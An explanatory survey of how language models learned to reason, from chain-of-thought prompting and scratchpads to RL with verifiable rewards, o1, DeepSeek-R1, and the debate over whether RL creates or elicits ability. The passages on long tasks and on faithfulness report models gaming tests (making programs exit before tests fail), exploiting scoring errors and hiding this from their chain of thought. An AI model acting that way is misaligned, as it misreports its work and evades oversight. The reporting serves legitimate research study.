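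## From worked steps in a prompt to trained reasoning

A model can reproduce every fact a question requires and still answer wrongly, because the answer takes several calculations. Models do much better on such questions when they first write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. At first, people got models to do this by putting worked examples in the prompt. Since 2024, developers have also rewarded models for right answers during training, which reinforces whatever steps lead to those answers. They call the resulting models reasoning models.

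### Why writing steps helps

A transformer does roughly the same amount of calculation for every token it generates. GPT-3 needs about two operations per weight, or 350 billion in total, whether the next token is "the" in a recipe or the first digit of a long sum. The depth of the calculation is also fixed, because GPT-3's layers run one after another and there are only 96 of them before the model has to produce a token. Writing out intermediate steps gets around this limit, because each new token goes back in at the first layer and becomes input for everything that follows.

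As a made-up example, suppose a bakery fills 14 trays with 12 buns each and sells 95 buns. How many are left? If the model answers at once, a single pass through the layers has to multiply 14 by 12, keep the result somewhere in the vectors, subtract 95 and make "73" the most probable next token. A model that writes steps might produce

14 × 12 = 168. 168 − 95 = 73.

A model that solves 14 × 12 − 95 in written steps has to compute only a product after "14 × 12 =" and only a difference after "168 − 95 =", where attention can read both numbers from the text. If the model gets each calculation right 97% of the time, it gets both right about 94% of the time, even if it could rarely produce 73 in one pass.

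Longer chains of reasoning are more likely to contain an error. A solution with 50 steps, each 99% reliable, is free of errors only 61% of the time, and later steps use any wrong number as input. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) observed that the models of the time had no way to correct their own errors, so they rarely recovered once a solution went wrong.

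### Scratchpads

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, suggested that language models struggled with long sums partly because they had to produce the answer in a single pass. They trained models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before the answer. The training text for 29 + 57 shows 9 + 7 giving a 6 and a carried 1, then 2 + 5 + 1 giving 8, and finally the answer, 86.

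The researchers fine-tuned models with up to a billion weights on 100,000 addition problems with numbers of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, the models with scratchpads learned to add, while those trained on answers alone failed at every size. On numbers with nine or ten digits, longer than any in training, the models with scratchpads improved with size, while those without failed completely.

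The benefit of scratchpads seems to come from writing the steps at the time of answering, rather than from the extra information the steps give the model during training. Nye and colleagues tested this by taking models trained with scratchpads and training them further to answer directly. These models did no better than models that had never seen a scratchpad.

A base model could also use a scratchpad without fine-tuning. Given four examples in the prompt, a model with 137 billion weights evaluated 20.1% of a set of polynomials correctly when it wrote out the steps and 8.8% when it didn't. Predicting the output of real Python programs was harder. After fine-tuning on 374 programming tasks, the model solved 5% of the test tasks when it listed the variables' values after each line and 10% when it answered directly. The researchers then had the model write 17,000 more programs and ran them to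 get correct traces. After training on these as well, the scratchpad version solved 17% and the direct version 5%.

The scratchpads used by Nye and colleagues had to fit into 512 tokens. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, notes that scratchpads grow with the computation and can become hard to use reliably over long sequences. Nye and colleagues also proposed using reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and let the model learn for itself how to use the scratchpad, which other researchers later did.

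### Chain-of-thought prompting

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) changed the prompt without changing the models' weights. They put eight word problems, with solutions worked out in ordinary sentences, before each test question. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of PaLM, Google's base model with 540 billion weights, from 17.9% to 56.9%. LaMDA, with 137 billion weights, improved from 6.5% to 14.3%, and UL2, with 20 billion, only from 4.1% to 4.4%. The smallest models did worse with steps than without because the steps they wrote were fluent but illogical.

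Variants of the prompt show that the gain came from useful intermediate text that the model could use when answering. In one variant, the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, which gave it extra passes through the layers but no intermediate results. In another, it wrote its reasoning after the answer. Both did about as well as a prompt with no steps. In a third, the model wrote only an equation before answering, which helped on easy problems but hardly at all on GSM8K, where turning the story into an equation is much of the difficulty.

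Examples may not even be necessary. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, started the model's answer with "Let's think step by step", let it continue, and then asked for the final answer in a second prompt. They tested the original GPT-3 and two of OpenAI's instruction-following versions on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems. These are the percentages of correct answers:

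| Prompt | GPT-3, base | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3.3 | 8.0 | 17.7 |
| Eight examples without steps | 8.1 | 14.0 | 33.7 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 19.0 | 47.8 | 78.7 |
| Eight examples with steps | 44.3 | 36.8 | 93.0 |

Worked examples were enough to make the base model write out its steps. The single sentence helped the base model too, but far less than it helped the versions trained to follow instructions. OpenAI published few details of how it trained those versions, so instruction tuning may not explain the whole difference. The sentence also worked without instruction tuning, raising PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 12.5% to 43.0%.

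Accuracy depended heavily on the wording. With text-davinci-002, adding "First," gave 77.3% and "Let's think" gave 57.5%, while "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8%, about the same as adding no sentence. Writing out steps also didn't help on every task. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%, partly because the model's reasoning led it to choose several options.

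None of these experiments changed the models' weights, so the models must already have been able to solve the problems, at least unreliably. Wei and colleagues found gains mainly at around 100 billion weights, but that threshold applied to the models of 2022. *TinyGSM* (2023) describes a model with 1.3 billion weights that reached 68.2% on GSM8K after fine-tuning on problems and Python solutions written by GPT-3.5.

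### Sampling many solutions

A model that writes steps can reach the same answer in different ways. Its probability of ending with a given answer is

p(answer | question) = Σ p(steps | question) × p(answer | question, steps)

with the sum running over all possible chains of thought. Suppose the most probable single chain for the bakery problem has a probability of 0.2 and adds the 95 buns by mistake, and three other chains with a probability of 0.15 each lead to 73. A program that always follows the most probable chain answers 263, although the model reaches 73 at least 45% of the time.

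Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 solutions to each problem and took the most common answer. This raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4% without further training. It helped base models of every size they tried, though UL2 gained only 3 points. Weighting each vote by the model's probability for the solution made no difference, because the model gave right and wrong solutions similar probabilities. Voting can't help when the most common answer is wrong, and it only works for answers that a program can compare, such as numbers.

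Another approach is to train a second model to choose. Cobbe and colleagues, who created GSM8K, did this in three stages.

1. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on about 7,500 problems with worked solutions written by people.
2. The model wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer.
3. They trained another copy of GPT-3, the verifier, to predict these labels.

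For each test problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the program kept the one with the highest verifier score. This improved results about as much as would be expected from making the model 30 times bigger. The written steps made a large difference here as well. A model with 6 billion weights scored 20.6% when fine-tuned on full solutions but only 5.2% when fine-tuned on final answers alone.

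Verifiers have the same weakness as the reward models in RLHF. With the smaller model, accuracy rose as the number of sampled solutions per problem increased to about 400, then fell, apparently because a larger sample was more likely to include a wrong solution that the verifier scored highly. Despite this weakness, the small *TinyGSM* model reached 81.5% on GSM8K with a verifier. Two years earlier, Cobbe and colleagues had estimated, by a naive extrapolation, that fine-tuning alone would need a model with 10¹⁶ weights to reach 80%.

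It is also hard to tell from a final answer where a solution went wrong. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and other OpenAI researchers had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first mistake in each. A verifier trained on these labels chose correct solutions to 78.2% of the competition problems in a test set, compared with 72.4% for one trained on final answers and 69.6% for majority voting. Step labels are expensive, however, and most later reasoning training has relied on final answers.

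### STaR, or training on successful solutions

Voting and verification improve the choice among solutions but leave the model that writes them unchanged. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) trained a model on its own solutions that reached the right answer. The researchers started with GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion weights, and a few worked examples in the prompt. The model attempted every training question, a program discarded the solutions with wrong answers, and the researchers fine-tuned the original model on the rest. They then repeated the process with the improved model.

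This loop stalls once the model can't solve any new training questions. To keep it going, the researchers told the model the right answer to each question it had failed and asked for steps leading to that answer. They then trained the model on those steps with the hint removed from the prompt, as if it had found them unaided.

On CommonsenseQA, STaR reached 72.5%, compared with 36.6% for the same model with examples in the prompt and 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone. A fine-tuned GPT-3, about 30 times larger, scored 73.0%. On addition, GPT-J began with under 1% accuracy for two-digit numbers, even with steps in the prompt. After 16 rounds, its overall accuracy on sums of up to five digits was 89.5%. For these sums, people had supplied the format of the steps, a digit-by-digit scratchpad like the one Nye and colleagues used.

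Zelikman and colleagues showed that their loop approximates reinforcement learning. If the reward r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the direction that raises the expected reward is the average, over sampled solutions, of

r × ∇ log p(steps, answer | question)

where ∇ stands for the small change to each weight that would increase the log-probability fastest. Wrong solutions contribute nothing, which is the same as discarding them. A right answer reached by bad reasoning counts in full, and on a question with five options even random guesses are right a fifth of the time. Confidence can suffer too. *EpiCaR* (2026) describes STaR as an "accuracy-first" method that often comes at a high cost in calibration.

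### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

RLVR turns this loop into full reinforcement learning. The name comes from the Allen Institute's Tulu 3 in late 2024, but the best-known version uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published earlier that year in *DeepSeekMath*. Each round works as follows.

1. The model writes a group of G solutions to the same problem.
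2. A program checks each one, for instance by comparing the final number with the known answer or running the code on test cases, and gives it a reward r.
3. The program computes each solution's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group.
4. The algorithm updates the model as in PPO, raising the probability of solutions with a positive advantage and lowering that of the others. Developers may add a KL penalty.

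The advantage of solution i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the model writes four solutions to a hard problem and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right solution gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If three of the four had been right, each right solution would get 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. The model therefore learns most from unusual results, whether a rare success or a rare failure.

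The group's average reward replaces PPO's value function, so the model learns nothing from a group whose solutions are all right or all wrong. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail every attempt in 96% of groups of four, but in groups of 64 it would succeed at least once in 47% of them. The problems that the starting model can already sometimes solve are therefore central to the dispute over whether RLVR adds reasoning ability.

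The reward is also coarse, because every token in a solution gets the same advantage, even those in a mistake that the model later corrected. Over many samples, steps that usually lead to right answers become more likely, but the training never identifies them directly.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, o1, as a preview in September 2024. Its announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, said that OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the model's chain of thought, but didn't disclose the starting model, the reward or the algorithm. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74%. Majority voting over 64 attempts raised this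 to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. The model's accuracy increased both with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each question.

DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its R1 models showed how such training works. The company applied GRPO to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion weights, with no supervised examples of reasoning. It rewarded the model for correct answers, which a program checked, and for putting its reasoning between the required tags. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models at this stage because it expected the model to exploit their mistakes. The resulting model, R1-Zero, scored 71.0% on AIME, up from 15.6%, and 86.7% with majority voting.

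During training, R1-Zero's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The reward did not depend on length, but longer solutions leave room for checking results and trying another method, and the model did both more often. Part of the growth may come from a flaw in the training algorithm, GRPO. Liu, Chen and colleagues pointed out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that the original version divides each solution's update by its length, so each token in a wrong solution of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in one of 1,000. This favours long wrong answers, and removing the division shortened them without lowering accuracy.

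R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often mixed languages, such as English and Chinese. A checker that tests only the final answer does not penalise this. DeepSeek therefore trained the released model, R1, in several stages. It first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of long, readable solutions, then applied GRPO with an extra reward for keeping to one language. The language reward slightly lowered accuracy. DeepSeek then collected about 600,000 correct reasoning examples from the resulting model, added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, and fine-tuned the base model on all of them. A last round of reinforcement learning combined checkable rewards with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, about the same as the full version of o1.

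The supervised data mainly made the model readable and useful outside mathematics and coding, since R1-Zero had already gained most of its accuracy without it. R1-Zero and its base model differ only in reinforcement learning, so comparing them isolates the effect of that training better than comparing GPT-4o with o1. But the trained model also writes far more tokens per problem, so the improvement reflects both training and extra computation when answering.

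In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) looked for the effects of both kinds of training inside small models by tracing which attention heads were active when Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved AIME problems. Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples activated many additional heads, most of which stayed active. GRPO activated fewer, and these appeared and disappeared as the reward rose and fell. The evidence that these heads cause the better reasoning is mixed. When the researchers disabled such heads in two small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions, the 2024 AIME score fell from 30.0% to 26.6% in one, a difference of one problem out of 30, and rose from 40.0% to 53.3% in the other.

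### From answers to completed jobs

The same training extends to tasks that take many actions. To fix a bug, for example, a model writes a command to search the code. Separate software runs the command and adds the output to the context, and the model then writes the next command. After the model edits some files and signals that it is finished, a set of tests runs on the result, and the reward is 1 if they pass. GRPO can then compare several attempts at the same bug, just as it compares solutions to a mathematics problem. It trains the model only on the tokens it wrote, not on the output of its commands. For other tasks, the check might be whether a form contains the right entries or a file has the required contents.

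The reward is even less informative on long tasks, where hundreds of actions may share a single reward. Tests are also an imperfect measure of whether the task is done. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), by Baker, Huizinga and other OpenAI researchers, describes a model that learned during training to make programs exit before the tests could fail. The model earned the reward without writing the requested code, and it often stated this plan openly in its chain of thought.

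METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress on such work with a "time horizon". It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve of each model's success rate against the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the success rate on that curve is 50%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 50% time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

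The last figure is a lower bound, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The horizon measures task difficulty in human working time, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works alone for 16 hours. At that difficulty, the model fails half the time. Tasks that a program can score are also the most suited to RLVR, so progress on jobs with vaguer goals may be slower.

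RLVR doesn't account for all of this growth. Between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview, developers also improved pretraining, instruction data and the software that connects models to tools, and let models use many more tokens per task. A better base model succeeds more often during training, so reinforcement learning has more successful attempts to reinforce. METR measured the finished systems, so its results don't separate the effects of these changes.

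### Whether the written steps show the real reasoning

The benefit of a chain of thought is easy to measure, but this doesn't show that the chain accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's solutions with right answers and found the reasoning valid in all but two, though even valid reasoning can be a justification for an answer that the model reached in another way.

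Reasoning written after the answer doesn't help, which suggests that when a problem is too long for a single pass, the answer must depend partly on the written steps. On easier questions, it may depend on them very little. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut chains short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the final answer changed. It changed often on some tasks and rarely on others.

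Other experiments add something to the prompt that influences the model's answer, then check whether the model mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions whose right answer was always option A. This pushed the models towards A on new questions and lowered accuracy by up to 36 points. Their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong option.

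Reasoning models reveal what influenced their answers only somewhat more often. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer into questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. The researchers also trained a model in settings where it could earn the reward by exploiting an error in the scoring. It learned to exploit the error on over 99% of prompts but, in most of these settings, its reasoning mentioned the exploit less than 2% of the time.

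Rewarding the final answer makes useful steps more probable, whether or not they fully describe the calculation. Rewarding steps for looking honest can make the description even less complete. When Baker and colleagues penalised their coding model for chains of thought that mentioned cheating, the model mostly stopped mentioning it but continued to cheat.

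## Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability or selects it

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) raised DeepSeek's base model from 15.6% to 71.0% on the AIME mathematics contest. The base model may already have been able to solve most of those problems, but only in a small share of its attempts, or it may have had no practical chance of solving them and learned how during training. Scores from single attempts can't distinguish these explanations, so researchers also count how many problems a model solves when it gets hundreds or thousands of attempts at each.

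### Pass@k

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and its score on a test is the average over the problems. Suppose a base model solves every problem in a test 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@100 is 87%. A trained model that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest scores 60% at every k. Someone who wants a single answer should use the trained model, yet from 46 attempts onwards the base model solves more of the test.

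Researchers estimate pass@k by sampling n answers, where n is at least k, and counting the number c that are correct. The estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. If 2 of 10 answers are correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Pass@k gives credit for a correct answer even if nobody could have picked it out from the wrong ones, so it measures what a model can reach rather than how useful it is.

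### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained with RLVR. For mathematics, they used Llama 3.1 8B and several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights, and gave them up to 1,024 attempts per problem on six tests. The trained models were well ahead with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a test of mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The base models had no worked examples in their prompts, which probably held them back. The pattern was the same for coding and visual problems, though most of the starting models in those experiments had already been instruction-tuned.

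The gap grew with training. These are the percentages for Qwen2.5-7B when Yue and colleagues trained it with GRPO on competition mathematics:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

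After 150 steps, pass@256 had fallen by less than a point, and it had risen by one point on MATH500, an easier test. The loss of coverage is therefore clearer for long training than for short. Most of the later gain in pass@1 also appeared only on the training problems.

On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. For two AIME problems, Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned the trained model's solutions about the same probability as its own more typical solutions. They concluded that RLVR makes a model sample its existing solutions more efficiently but lose some rarer ones.

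Distillation, which here means fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's solutions, had a different effect. DeepSeek had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions by its R1 model, and the distilled model beat the base model at every k in the comparison. A model of this size can therefore learn to solve problems that its base version doesn't solve. R1's solutions contain steps that the base model would rarely write, whereas ordinary RLVR trains a model only on its own solutions.

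### Longer training, and a count of gains and losses

Liu, Diao and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that these experiments stopped too early and covered too few subjects. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for much longer than usual and on more kinds of task. To keep it exploring, they used a KL penalty for drifting from a reference model, which they periodically replaced with a newer copy of the model being trained. They reported that the trained model solved problems its starting model could not, mainly in areas where the starting model was weak.

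Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), including several of the ProRL researchers, tested this claim problem by problem in *The Invisible Leash*. They sampled 1,024 to 16,384 answers per question for the main comparisons, and 256 for OLMo 2, then sorted the questions by which models had solved them at least once.

| Trained model and questions | Solved by both | Only by the trained model | Only by the starting model | By neither |
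|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B v2, mathematics | 1,349 | 9 | 62 | 127 |
| ProRL 1.5B v2, other subjects | 1,039 | 39 | 113 | 666 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus 14B, all | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2 1B, mathematics | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

ProRL solved 48 questions that its starting model had not, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. The starting model had left 841 questions unsolved, so ProRL could have gained many more, but it solved only 6% of them. Every model in the study lost more questions than it gained, though only slightly more for the 14-billion-weight models.

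Some of these changes must be due to chance. A model that solves a question once in 4,096 attempts on average will solve it at least once in only 63% of runs of that length, so two identical models would get different results on nearly half of such questions. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, and the counts were 48 and 175.

ProRL did succeed on some puzzles. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, training raised first-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, although the starting and trained models both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, an earlier version of ProRL stayed ahead of the starting model at every number of attempts shown. DeepSeek had already distilled R1's reasoning into the starting model, and a model without that preparation might have had more to gain from reinforcement learning.

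Wu and colleagues also compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using the same base model and problems. On Minerva, DAPO scored 40.8% with one attempt and SFT scored 36.0%. With 256 attempts, SFT reached 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and DAPO 55.1%. SFT had the advantage of worked solutions, which contain far more information than a reward for the final answer.

### Improvement from random rewards, and from none

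If RLVR mainly strengthens existing tendencies, a poor reward might work almost as well as a good one. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues found that Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers, while Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from such rewards. A random reward contains no information about which solutions are right, so the improvement must have come from tendencies the Qwen models already had, such as working through problems in code. The result also makes conclusions drawn from Qwen alone less secure, and much RLVR research uses Qwen.

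Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, left out training altogether. They sampled from a base model in a way that favours solutions it already considers probable, with

q(y) ∝ p(y)^α

where p(y) is the base model's probability for a whole solution y and α is greater than 1. On several tests, single answers drawn this way were about as accurate as those of a model trained with GRPO, and they kept more variety.

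This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose a solution can begin in two ways. The first opening has a probability of 0.4 and always leads to the same solution. The second has a probability of 0.6 and leads to ten different solutions, each with a probability of 0.06. Squaring the probabilities of the two openings and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the first opening 31%. Doing the same with the probabilities of whole solutions gives it 82%, because it leads to the most probable solution. Sampling from q without listing every solution takes many rounds of rewriting and comparing, so the method avoids training but needs more computation per answer.

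Karan and Du's result is strong evidence that good single answers can come from a base model's own probabilities, without a checker. It doesn't show that all of RLVR's gains come from those probabilities, because their method makes a solution even rarer if the base model assigns it a very low probability.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k counts lucky guesses, which are common on tests like AIME because it has only 1,000 possible answers. A program that guessed at random would be right at least once in 1,024 attempts on 64% of the problems. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts a correct answer only if the chain of thought that led to it is also correct and complete.

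Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is stronger evidence because those problems were released after the base model's training data cutoff. The models differed little on two easier tests because the base model needed only a few attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. The researchers suggest that Minerva's physics problems and free-form answers were too unlike the training problems, which all had whole-number answers.

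They also explain why a reward for answers can improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions use valid reasoning, and these reach the right answer 90% of the time, compared with 30% for the others. The average reward is then 0.42. In a large group of samples, GRPO gives solutions with valid reasoning an average advantage of +0.97 and the others an average of −0.24, so valid reasoning becomes more common. In general, if v is the share of valid solutions, a and b are the two success rates, and s is the standard deviation of the reward, the averages are

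valid: (1 − v)(a − b) / s  invalid: −v(a − b) / s

Training favours valid reasoning whenever a is greater than b, but it still rewards flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training themselves, the model learned to give the right answer to most of the easier training questions almost every time, but many of its solutions to those questions still contained flaws.

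This argument is compatible with Yue and colleagues' account, because it describes how valid solutions that the model already samples become more common. The CoT-Pass@K results do challenge that account, but they depend on the judge. Wen and colleagues used a reasoning model with 8 billion weights as the judge, ran it several times on each solution and checked some verdicts by hand. The judge might still mark a base model's brief solutions as incomplete more often than a trained model's detailed ones.

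Yue and colleagues had also checked for lucky guesses. They removed 12 AIME problems that a smaller base model could sometimes guess without reasoning, and the curves still crossed on the other 18. They then read the base model's successful solutions to the hardest of these. Of six problems with a clear verdict, five had at least one valid solution. The sample is small and comes from a different model, so it doesn't refute Wen and colleagues, but it suggests that guessing explains only part of the base models' success at high k.

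### Training on problems the model never solves

A third reply is to accept that ordinary RLVR stays close to the base model and try to fix the cause, which is that a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from problems on which every attempt fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) designed a procedure for these problems and ran it for three rounds in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

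1. The model attempts every training problem up to 256 times, and the researchers sort the problems by how many attempts the first success took.
2. A stronger model writes detailed solutions to 20 problems, of which 10 took the model more than 32 attempts and 10 defeated it entirely. The researchers fine-tune the model on these solutions.
3. They run GRPO on problems hard enough to be useful but easy enough that some attempts succeed.

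Across five models and three mathematics tests, the curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The starting models had failed all 256 attempts on 538 problems in total. After the curriculum, they solved 226 of these but failed 38 that they had solved before, or about one loss for every six gains. This left 350 problems unsolved.

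This is the clearest case here of training that extends the range of problems models can solve, but the gain may not come from reinforcement learning. The teacher's solutions are a small amount of distillation, which Yue and colleagues had already found to expand coverage. Cai and colleagues compared the starting models, ordinary RLVR and the full curriculum, but did not include a model that received the teacher's solutions without the reinforcement learning.

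The starting scores are also strangely low. One of the five models is the 8-billion-weight reasoning model that Wen and colleagues used to judge AIME solutions. In these tests, it solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt and only 16.7% within 256 attempts. The test settings probably prevented it from finishing its answers or presenting them properly. If so, part of the improvement may come from learning to answer within those settings.

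### New attention heads

Park and colleagues found attention heads that are active only after post-training. The same heads already exist in the base model, so finding them active does not by itself show that post-training created a new reasoning ability.

Park and colleagues therefore took the model from before GRPO and multiplied the output of some of these heads by 1.3. Its score on a mathematics test rose from 56 to 60, but its scores on AIME 2024 and another contest fell. Changing the strength of existing heads can thus reproduce some of the good and bad effects of training. They conclude that GRPO mostly improves the use of existing pathways. Supervised fine-tuning activated many more heads than GRPO, which fits the finding that distillation changes more of what a model can do.

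### Accessible support

In the evidence above, SFT on a stronger model's solutions expanded coverage, while reinforcement learning usually narrowed it. This fits poorly with the common summary that SFT imitates and reinforcement learning discovers. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, instead distinguish eliciting capabilities from creating them. They define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and training. Elicitation makes behaviours inside this set more reliable, and creation changes the set.

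The word "practically" is essential, because a language model gives every possible text some probability above zero. Li and Liu distinguish four regimes:

| Regime | What the base model does | What post-training needs |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Produces the behaviour easily | Examples or rewards that make it consistent |
| Tail reweighting | Produces it rarely, but often enough to find by repeated sampling | A way to select the rare successes |
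| Barrier-crossing discovery | Gets stuck at improbable intermediate steps | Search, rewards for useful steps, tools or feedback from an environment |
| Unsupported | Produces nothing that training could reinforce | New data, a stronger base model or another source of information |

Learning a tone or format usually belongs to the first regime. Most of the gains Yue and colleagues measured belong to the second, where a large jump in pass@1 is easy to mistake for a new ability. A rare answer with a high reward can quickly become the usual one under the reweighting formula from RLHF. Training in the last two regimes requires something beyond a reward on ordinary samples, such as the teacher's solutions in the curriculum experiment.

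Li and Liu accept that reinforcement learning can help create abilities, for instance when it reinforces solutions that a search program found. They credit the whole system in such cases, because without the search there would have been nothing new for the reward to select. They also point out that many comparisons of SFT with reinforcement learning are unfair, because only reinforcement learning gets a checker. A fairer comparison would use SFT on the model's own verified solutions, as in STaR.

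There is no single agreed way to measure accessible support, and what it includes depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. A solution that appears once in 10,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000 attempts and is almost certain to appear in 100,000. Accessible support also depends on the length of the task. If a job takes 50 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it will finish the whole job about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 99%, the model will finish about 61% of the time. This training elicits steps the model could already do, but within any realistic number of attempts it also creates the ability to finish the job.

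### Measuring teaching in bits

Another approach is to measure how much information a model takes from its training examples. If it already has the ability, a few examples should be enough to bring it out. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

where ℓᵢ is the loss on the answer to example i just before the model trains on it, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples.

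An example with two people shows why this measures information. They have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only one of them has the answers. She sends the answers to the other person one at a time, in a code that uses fewer bits for answers to which the model assigns higher probability. After each answer, both people train their copies on it. The sum in brackets is the total number of bits she sends. At the end, the other person has the trained model but would still need n × L bits to learn the answers to n new questions. Subtracting n × L from the total gives the information the model has gained that helps with new questions.

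Suppose that training on 100 examples reduces the loss from 4 bits per answer to 1. If the loss drops after the first five examples, the losses add up to 115 bits and the EDL is 15. If the loss falls steadily over all 100, they add up to about 250 bits and the EDL is about 150. Both models start and finish with the same scores, but the first needed a tenth of the information, which suggests elicitation.

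Donoway and colleagues use simple theoretical models to predict how EDL behaves in other cases. Training on random answers gives an EDL of about zero however long it lasts, because nothing the model memorises helps with new questions. When training teaches something new, the gain can be delayed. For example, if a task combines 100 separate concepts and each example covers one at random, it takes about 519 examples on average to see them all, and the information gained per example rises as the set nears completion, then falls. Learning an answer format can produce an early burst that looks like elicitation, so Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the tokens of the answer itself.

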